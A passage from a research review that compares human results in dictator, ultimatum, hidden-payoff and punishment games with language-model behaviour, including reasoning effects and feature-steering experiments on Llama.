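Small samples probably explain much of the disagreement between individual studies. Flage counted 14 studies that found more generosity in the taking version, three that found less and 16 that found no significant difference. The pooled difference is 0.26 standard deviations. An experiment needs about 230 people in each version for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. With 35 in each, the chance is about 20%. Half of the 144 dictator results had fewer than 36 subjects. Le Zhang's thesis also found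 that dictator experiments had notably low statistical power.

Adding an option to take money to an ordinary giving game reduces giving. Engel had found no significant change, but Zhang and Ortmann (2013), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated the analysis and found a substantial reduction, as in List's experiment. They otherwise found Engel's results robust.

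The reduction disappeared in Zhang's thesis when giving was measured from a reference point other than the original endowment. List's averages show why the reference point matters. When dictators could only give, they gave $1.33 out of a possible $5, or 27%. When they could also take up to $5, they took $2.48, which left the recipient $2.52 better off than the most selfish choice would have. That is 25% of the possible $10, so by this measure they were almost as generous as when they could only give. They may have been choosing a position within the range of options, which people who care only about the final payoffs would not do.

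Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 studies (3,233 participants) that varied the sum to be divided. Dictators gave a slightly smaller share of larger sums, by 0.14 standard deviations. If individual gifts have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, that is a drop of 3 or 4 points.

The drop was larger in studies where the sums differed more. Lehtinen describes an extreme case from villages in Bangladesh, where dictators gave 25% of a day's wages but only 3.7% of about five months' income. But when the money started with the recipient, dictators left 29% of the small sum and 33% of the large one. The claim that people become selfish when the stakes are high enough would therefore hold only when the game is described as giving rather than taking.

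### Offers and refusals in the ultimatum game

Ultimatum offers vary less than dictator gifts. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4%. *Social preferences across different populations* found an average of 42.6% across 96 results, whose individual averages ranged from 25% to 57%.

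The size of the sum has little effect. Larney and colleagues found a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that offers fell by less than 6 points between the smallest sum in their data and the largest, which was about a sixth of a year's income per person.

This makes the villagers in Northeast India unusual, since their average offer halved as the sum grew. Even for the smallest sum, they offered 24% on average, which was less than the average of any of the 96 groups, so they are a poor human benchmark for the ten language models that Polachek and colleagues tested.

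The pooled averages imply an offer gap of about 12 points, but the gap depends heavily on the country:

| | Dictator gift (%) | Ultimatum offer (%) | Offer gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least developed country | 36.5 | 42.5 | 6.0* |
| Most developed country | 20.6 | 38.3 | 17.7 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

These are estimates from a statistical model, and they differ mainly because of the dictator gifts. People in the least developed country would offer only slightly more than those in the most developed one, but would give far more when the recipient had no veto.

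In one version of the analysis, dictators gave about 6 points less in laboratories than elsewhere, while proposers offered about 3 points more. Nearly all the laboratory experiments used students, so the difference may come from the participants rather than the setting. Dictators still gave less where economic development was higher, even after the analysis took this into account.

The usual explanation for the gap, fear of rejection, has good support. Bellemare and colleagues' model used proposers' expectations of responders and correctly predicted how many dictators would give nothing.

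#### Why one refusal rate is not enough

Responders refused 16% of offers on average in Oosterbeek and colleagues' data, but this rate varied much more between studies than the offers did. The refusal rate also depends on what proposers offer. If every proposer offered half, responders would refuse almost none of the offers, even if they would have turned down 30%.

Comparing refusals of the same offer avoids this problem, but the rates still differ. In three experiments described earlier, the proposer chose between an even split and keeping 80%. Responders refused the 20% offer 19% of the time in Ferraz and colleagues' human data, 33% in Buskens and colleagues' experiment and 44% in Falk and colleagues'.

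Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders were less willing to accept an offer when they had to state in advance the lowest offer they would accept. Responders' behavior also varied by region, though proposers' did not. Cultural traits such as those measured by international surveys explained almost none of the regional difference.

People therefore refuse low offers in many places, but the rate varies, and villagers on Yasawa Island rarely refused them. Experiments by Blount and by Falk and colleagues also provide good evidence that a dislike of unequal payoffs is not the only reason people refuse.

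### Avoiding information about the recipient

Vu and colleagues combined 56 treatment effects from hidden-payoff games, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% of participants chose not to learn how their choice would affect the recipient. According to Medical Xpress (2023), people were 15.6 percentage points less likely to be generous when they could remain ignorant than when they were told the consequences.

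The effect is real but much smaller than in the early experiments. The share of fair choices fell by 37 percentage points in the experiment by Dana and colleagues and by 56 points in the one by Larson and Capra.

*Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (2025), by Catherine Molho and colleagues, found the effect in a much more varied sample of 7,978 people. The researchers published their plan in advance. Participants were more generous when they received information about the consequences than when they could avoid it. People who were more prone to guilt also responded more to the information.

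Being observed by strangers had a negligible effect on generosity. This counts against Fahrenwaldt and colleagues' view that concern about what others think is the main cause of moral wiggle room. But Molho (2025) cautions that observers who can affect someone's future reputation might have a much larger effect. The information effect also varied in strength between countries, for unknown reasons.

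#### How much of the avoidance protects an image

Vu and colleagues concluded that selfishness is the main reason people stay ignorant. Their evidence was partly that people who stay ignorant make more selfish choices. A recent experiment in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler, 2026) challenges this inference. Someone who doesn't know how their choice affects the other person has no good reason to choose the option that pays them less, so they will choose the selfish option even if they stayed ignorant only because they were not paying attention.

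The same people made choices in three settings. In the first, they divided money between themselves and a charity, and in the second, between two charities. In the third, one charity received the same amount whatever they chose, so there was no conflict between the recipients. In each setting, participants chose once with all the payoffs visible and once with some hidden unless they clicked to see them.

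| Who receives the money | Stayed ignorant (%) | Change in choices when payoffs could stay hidden (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The participant and a charity | 22.5 | 12.1 |
| Two charities | 20.4 | 12.5 |
| Two charities, one with a fixed amount | 13.5 | 5.7 |

The effect was about the same when all the money went to charity as when people's own money was at stake. If people stayed ignorant mainly to excuse their own selfishness, it should have been much larger when they could keep some of the money. Some people may want to avoid a difficult tradeoff even when they have nothing to gain from avoiding it.

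Image still seems to matter for some participants. People who stayed ignorant only when their own money was at stake made 41% of the ignorant choices in that setting. But 43% of these people were selfish even when they could see all the payoffs, so they did not need an excuse. Another 52% were generous when they saw the payoffs and selfish when they could avoid seeing them, as the image explanation predicts. This second group made about 21% of the ignorant choices (0.41 × 0.52). Exley and Kessler similarly attributed between about a fifth and a third of avoidance to image.

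Vu and colleagues had another reason to suspect that people protect their self-image. Participants who chose to learn the consequences were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than those who were told automatically, which suggests that less generous people are more likely to stay ignorant. But in tho Pesch and colleagues' experiment, people who put less weight on others' payoffs were also more likely to stay ignorant in the third setting, where they had no selfish choice to excuse. They may have stayed ignorant because they were less interested in what happened to the charities.

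### Punishing on behalf of others

Experiments on third-party punishment have very different designs, which makes their results harder to pool. But in both Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment and Liu and colleagues', people punished more when the split was less equal, even though the rules and payments differed.

How many people punish is much less certain. About 60% of observers did in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, compared with 17% of witnesses in Pedersen and colleagues'. The experiments differ in several ways, so the two results do not show which difference matters most.

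The explanation is also in dispute, because envy, image concern and the design of the experiments could each account for some of the punishment.

### From the laboratory to everyday life

Lehtinen concludes that applying dictator-game results to life outside the laboratory is neither simple nor well studied. List remarks that students rarely send cash to strangers in everyday life. This is a reason to doubt that the results apply there, but it doesn't test whether they do, because the most generous students in the laboratory could still be the most generous elsewhere.

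A proper test would check whether the people who give more in the game also do more for others outside it. Finding similar game averages in a village and a university would not be enough, because the averages could match even if different kinds of people were generous in each place.

Comparisons between societies give mixed results. *Social preferences across different populations* cites work by Joseph Henrich and colleagues in small-scale societies, where people with more exposure to markets gave more as dictators and offered more as proposers. Engel, however, found that dictators gave less in more economically developed countries. Neither result shows that a person who gives more in the game is more generous in daily life.

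In the dictator game, the gender difference in giving depends on who receives the money. *Are Women More Generous Than Men?* (Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, 2020) analyzed the individual choices of 15,016 people from 53 studies. Women gave 2.3 percentage points more than men when the recipient was an anonymous individual, but 10.9 points more when it was a charity. Someone who used the ordinary game to predict charitable giving would therefore greatly underestimate the gender difference.

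Refusing low offers seems to predict generosity poorly, judging by Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues' study of extraordinarily altruistic adults.

People do avoid inconvenient information in everyday life. Tho Pesch and colleagues give the example of people who care about animals but ignore how their meat was produced. Such behavior makes the hidden-payoff game realistic, but it does not show that someone who avoids information in the game will also avoid it when shopping.

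### Grades for the human findings

The grades below are judgments based on this evidence. "Strong" means that large or varied studies agree, "moderate" means that the main claim has support but also important exceptions, and "weak" means that the evidence is limited or conflicts.

| Human finding | Does the effect recur? | Does the usual explanation hold? | Does it predict behavior elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
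| Dictators give money away | **Strong.** Hundreds of results agree | **Weak.** A wish for fair payoffs cannot explain the effects of options and wording | **Weak.** Few tests, and results change with the recipient |
| Proposers offer more when there is a veto | **Strong.** The gap is small in less developed countries | **Moderate.** Fear of rejection explains much of the gap, but beliefs vary | **Weak.** Only indirect evidence from comparisons between societies |
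| Responders refuse low offers | **Strong** in most places, but rates vary widely | **Moderate.** Both payoffs and intentions matter | **Weak.** Refusal did not distinguish very altruistic people |
| People avoid learning whom they hurt | **Strong.** The effect is smaller than first reported | **Moderate.** Image explains some avoidance, but probably not most | **Weak.** Similar behavior exists, but the game may not predict it |
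| Observers pay to punish unfairness | **Moderate.** The pattern recurs, but the amount is uncertain | **Weak.** Envy and the design of the game remain possible causes | **Weak.** Far fewer people punish when they have other options |

### Choosing a human benchmark

The average ultimatum offer, about 40% to 43%, is the most reliable human figure. The average dictator gift, about 28% to 31%, is a reasonable benchmark for a neutral game with unearned money and an anonymous recipient, but not for a game with a charity, earned money or an option to take money.

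Researchers should report the range between human groups as well as the average. For example, GPT-4o gave 49.6% in Li and Shirado's dictator game, more than the average of any of the 144 human groups. Four of the six models in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum experiment also made average offers outside the range of the 96 human groups. These results are more informative than knowing that a model missed the human average by a few points.

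The other figures need more care. Researchers should compare a model's refusals with people's at each offer size, not with the overall rate of 16%. The 40% of people who avoid information in hidden-payoff games include some who are inattentive or want to avoid a tradeoff, so a model that avoids it equally often is not necessarily protecting its image. It is better to compare how often the model avoids the information when its own payoff is at stake and when it isn't. For third-party punishment, researchers would do better to test people in the same game than to use a general benchmark.

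Testing people with the same prompt is the safest choice for the other games too, because it keeps the wording and the options the same. Payment remains a problem, because the meta-analyses of ultimatum offers included only games with real money, which a language model never receives. Lehtinen reports that Engel found no significant difference between real and hypothetical dictator games, but Flage found that people took less from recipients when the money was hypothetical. Researchers could pay half of the human participants and compare the model with both halves.

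Even a close match would not show that a model shares a human motive. A program that gives half in 56% of its runs and nothing in the rest matches the human average of 28%, but it never gives the intermediate amounts that about four in ten people choose. Matching the full distribution would be stronger evidence that the program behaves like a group of people, but a program that had memorized the distribution could also match it.

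The same problem affected Araujo and Uhlig's results. Llama 3.3 70B's average offer was closer to the human average than any other model's, but only because it mixed very generous offers with low ones. This mix depended largely on whose money was at stake, and no meta-analysis of human offers could have revealed it.

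## Reading several games together

When one agent plays several games, its choices in one game can rule out motives that would explain its choices in another. An offer of 40 out of 100 in the ultimatum game could come from an agent that maximizes its own money or from one that copies people. In the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the offer, the money-maximizing agent gives nothing, while the copying agent gives about 28.

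The table shows what five simple agents would do in one-shot games with 100 units. The responders accept an offer of 40 often enough to make it the most profitable offer. The inequality-averse agent has Fehr-Schmidt weights of 1 on being behind and 0.6 on being ahead. The image-concerned agent wants money and to look fair, and thinks others see what it gives but not whether it looks at hidden payoffs. The rule-follower splits equally whenever it divides something, and otherwise wants money. The hidden-payoff game uses Dana and colleagues' original payoffs, in which the selfish option pays the chooser a dollar more.

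| Agent | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Lowest offer it accepts | Pays to punish a stranger's unfair split | Hidden payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff maximizer with accurate beliefs | 0 | 40 | 1 | Never | Doesn't look, takes the extra dollar |
| Inequality-averse | 50 | 50 | About 33 | Yes, if punishing is cheap enough | Looks, gives up the dollar in a conflict |
| Image-concerned | Up to 50 | 40 to 50 | 1 | Only if others will see it | Doesn't look, takes the extra dollar |
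| "Always split equally" | 50 | 50 | 1 | Never | Looks, picks the equal split if there is one |
| Imitator of published human results | 28 on average | 40 to 43 on average | Refuses 20 in 19% to 44% of runs | In 17% to 60% of runs | Doesn't look in 40% of runs |

No two rows are the same, but some pairs become indistinguishable in all four games if the agents differ slightly from these descriptions:

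| Pair | When they behave the same | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse agent and rule-follower | The inequality-averse agent doesn't mind being behind | A tripled dictator game with equal starting sums, where only the rule-follower gives |
| Payoff maximizer and image-concerned agent | The image-concerned agent thinks nobody will see its choices | Telling it that the recipient will learn what it did |
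| Rule-follower and image-concerned agent | The image-concerned agent thinks somebody sees everything, including whether it looks | A setting where people approve of keeping the money |
| Inequality-averse agent and image-concerned agent | The same, if refusing and punishing also win approval | Only a choice that the agent believes is private |

The last pair is the hardest to separate in a language model, because a model may assume that somebody reads everything it writes.

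The imitator stands out because published human results vary so much, but an agent that shared people's mixture of motives would produce the same pattern of results. Models often fail to match that pattern anyway. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, most models paid to punish others in repeated games, but the models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions to the group, even though punishment is supposed to raise contributions.

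A set of games can also show that none of the five descriptions fits a model. For example, none of the agents described would offer less when the recipient can veto the offer than when the recipient cannot, so a model that did would match none of them.

### Giving and punishing with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado tested the same models in three giving games and three punishment games. They compared models from five developers with the same developers' reasoning versions, and ran each game 100 times per model. All of these models are now far behind the best ones.

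The giving games were the dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could keep 100 points or give them up so that the partner received 200. In the public goods game, four players could each put 100 points into a pot that was doubled and split equally among all four, so each contributor got back only 50 points from their own 100.

One of the three punishment games was the ultimatum game, in which the model stated the lowest offer it would accept. In the other two, the model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from another player who had either failed to return the model's gift or taken points from a stranger.

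Each cell shows the result without reasoning, then with it:

| Models | Dictator gift (%) | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | Contributed to the pot (%) | Lowest acceptable offer (%) | Punished its own partner (%) | Punished for a stranger (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50, 42 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 10, 7 | 13, 4 | 98, 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47, 30 | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 9, 8 | 100, 74 | 100, 81 |
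| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 49, 28 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 10, 22 | 90, 79 | 95, 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41, 32 | 100, 96 | 99, 93 | 20, 22 | 92, 74 | 97, 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, with extended thinking | 50, 10 | 100, 0 | 64, 0 | 28, 21 | 96, 57 | 100, 59 |

The reasoning version gave or cooperated less in all 15 comparisons. The results for punishment were less consistent. All five reasoning versions punished their own partners less often, but the DeepSeek and Claude versions demanded higher offers and punished slightly more often on behalf of a stranger. The claim in the paper's abstract that reasoning models consistently enforce norms less is therefore too strong.

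Some of the differences between o1 and GPT-4o may come from training rather than reasoning, since they are different models. Li and Shirado partly addressed this by asking GPT-4o to reason in a set number of steps. It contributed to the pot in 96% of runs when it answered directly and in 33% when it wrote 15 steps first. The comparisons for Claude and Qwen are also cleaner, because the researchers only switched extended thinking on or off. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 100% to 96% for Claude and from 100% to zero for Qwen, so reasoning does not push every model toward self-interest to the same degree.

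#### What the combinations rule out

None of the reasoning models behaved like a pure payoff maximizer. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated or contributed, but it gave away 28% in the dictator game and always paid to punish on a stranger's behalf.

GPT-4o's results are hard to explain by inequality aversion. Its average threshold of 10% implies a Fehr-Schmidt weight on being behind, *a*, of about 0.125. In the game with the stranger, each point spent on punishment narrows the offender's lead over the model by 4 and the model's own lead over the victim by 1. The formula averages these over the two other players, so each point changes the model's utility by

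−1 + 2*a* + *b*/2

With *a* = 0.125, this is positive only if *b*, the weight on being ahead, is above 1.5. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is below 1, which implies that GPT-4o would almost never punish, but it punished in 98% of runs. Envy and revenge are also unlikely explanations, because GPT-4o rarely punished a partner who had wronged it. A norm against taking from others fits the results better, as does a wish to look principled.

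Inequality aversion could explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave away half as a dictator but cooperated in only 3% of prisoner's dilemmas, even though the two results seem inconsistent. If the partner defects, a cooperator ends up with nothing while the partner has 300. An agent with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.6 should therefore cooperate only if it thinks its partner is more than 83% likely to cooperate too. The study didn't include a question about what the models expected their partners to do.

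The gifts are also weaker evidence of intrinsic fairness than they appear. Li and Shirado ended the description of every game by stating that future interaction "is uncertain", to avoid the selfish behavior that people often show in a known last round. A model that gave half may have done so because it could get something in return later. A repeat of the study would benefit from a version that rules out future contact.

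### Differences between developers and generations

Affonso tested far more games and models, with 25 models from seven developers playing 38 games. The models performed similarly in games of competition, coordination and strategic depth. For example, their scores on an index of competitiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38. But cooperation rates in games such as the prisoner's dilemma varied widely, from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

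The similar results in competitive games provide little evidence about fairness, because a fair agent and a selfish one have much the same reasons to bid well in an auction. But the results make it less likely that the uncooperative models simply misunderstood the games.

Affonso also reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across generations of OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across generations of Google models. These trends depend heavily on which models are compared. The OpenAI series ends with one of the company's smallest models, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the slightly older Gemini 3 Pro. The results don't show a steady trend in cooperation at either company, but users still can't assume that a new model will cooperate as much as the one it replaces.

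The models also faced different opponents. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move, while the other 16 also played one another. This matters because many models returned whatever treatment they received. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 68.5% and 5%.

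Opus's opponents cooperated in about 72% of the rounds behind these figures, and Haiku's in about 50%. If Haiku kept the same two rates but faced opponents as cooperative as Opus's, it would cooperate about 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%. So the difference in opponents could explain much of the gap between the two models, although Opus's cooperation probably made some of its opponents more cooperative.

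The paper reports few results for the games most relevant to fairness. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. These offers seem to come from ten-round games, so they may be strategic. The models also played the dictator game and third-party punishment, but the paper doesn't report separate results for either, so we can't tell whether Anthropic's models would have been as generous if the recipient couldn't reject the offer. Affonso has published the data, so other researchers could calculate each model's offer gap.

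Affonso argues that cooperativeness and hard bargaining are separate traits, because models that cooperated more did not demand less when two players each claimed a share of the same pot. But Affonso also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41% in this game, less than OpenAI's newest models. Anthropic's models were also more cooperative, so the two traits may be related.

### Steering one model through several games

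Behavior alone can't show whether a model's choices in different games have the same internal cause. Zhang and colleagues looked for a shared cause in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small model whose giving in the dictator game fell from 46% to 22% under a "selfish" persona.

Each layer of a language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, programs that rewrite these numbers as a combination of a few "features", many of them linked to recognizable concepts. They compared the features at the end of two prompts that differed only in the word "generous" or "selfish". They repeated the comparison with eight variations, such as different sums or the words "prosocial" and "egoistic", and kept only the features that shifted in the same direction every time. The 2,048 strongest of these made up 0.024% of all features.

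To test whether these features affected the gifts, the researchers copied their values from one prompt to the other. One group of 328 features was relatively more active in tasks that require several steps of reasoning. Giving these features their "selfish" values while the model read the "generous" prompt lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two personas. Making the same change to 327 features linked to quicker judgments lowered the average gift by 1.0 point, and making it to a random set of other candidate features lowered it by 0.6 points.

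The researchers then combined the differences in these two groups of features into a steering vector, **f**, which they could add to the activations under a prompt with no persona:

**h**′ = **h** + α**f**

Here **h** is the model's original activations in a given layer, and α sets the direction and strength of the change. A positive α pushes the model toward its "generous" state and a negative α toward its "selfish" one.

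The vector came from the dictator game but also affected other games. In the trust game, the model invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. Positive steering also raised the model's ultimatum offers, the lowest ultimatum offer it would accept and its contributions to a public good, and negative steering lowered them. Answers to three short reasoning puzzles hardly changed.

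#### Whether the shared cause is a disposition

These results are better evidence of a common cause than similar behavior in several games would be, because the researchers changed something inside the model and its choices changed too. But they don't show that the common cause is a general disposition to be fair.

The features may represent the persona that the prompts asked for. Adding the vector could then work like a hidden instruction to be generous, which a model that understands the word would follow in many games. This would explain why the effect carries over between games but would not show that the same features produce the model's generosity when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

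Cook and colleagues used a similar method, and their results have the same problem. They contrasted prompts for "a fair and equitable agent" and "a rationally optimizing agent" in their currency-trading story, then applied the difference to the plain dictator game. This moved gifts considerably toward half or nothing, and at extreme strengths it made even Gemma 3 share, but the shifts were generally slight in the trading story.

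Positive steering raised the model's acceptance thresholds in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which doesn't fit generosity well, because a generous responder who cares about the proposer should accept less. Inequality aversion would explain both the larger gifts and the higher thresholds, as would a simple push toward equal splits, whatever the model's role. The researchers could test the persona explanation by putting "generous" and "selfish" in the responder's prompt. If "generous" lowers the threshold while steering raises it, the vector must contain something other than the persona.

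Steering might also just make the model favor certain numbers. In every game the model answered with a whole number, and positive steering made that number larger. Some of the features directly promote words such as "zero" or "50". The puzzles are a weak check on this because each has one correct answer, which a small push may not change. A simple alternative is to ask dictators how much they will keep. Their answer should then fall if positive steering makes the model more generous, and rise if it just pushes the model toward larger numbers.

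In the trust game, an investor may send more out of generosity or because it expects more back. *Social Priors* (2026) measured the two separately in models trained to be prosocial or antisocial. Each model chose how much of $10 to invest and, in a separate context, estimated how much it would get back if it sent everything. In the main experiment, the prosocial models expected more back than the antisocial ones when they had no record of the other player's behavior. Any larger investments by the prosocial models could therefore partly reflect optimism.

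In OLMo, another model in the study, the prosocial version by contrast sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 on average and the antisocial version sent $1.10. They expected similar returns of $12.60 and $13.20, so optimism can't explain why the prosocial version sent more. Both expected to get back more than $10, so by their own estimates, either would have earned more on average by sending everything. Zhang and colleagues could also ask their steered model how much it expects to get back.

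#### Stronger tests of a shared cause

Researchers could look for the features without using persona words by comparing the model's activations on neutral prompts where it gives half with those where it gives little. If the same features appeared, the persona explanation would become less likely. Researchers could also switch off the original features under a neutral prompt. A large fall in giving would suggest that the model's ordinary generosity depends on them.

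Researchers should also test steering in third-party punishment and the hidden-payoff game, where the agents in the first table differ most clearly. A vector that strengthens inequality aversion should make the model punish more and look at the hidden payoffs more often. One that strengthens a rule to split equally should increase looking but not punishment. Looking is a yes-or-no choice, so a general push toward larger numbers could not explain more frequent looking. Researchers would still need to check that the model doesn't also look more often when the information affects nobody else.
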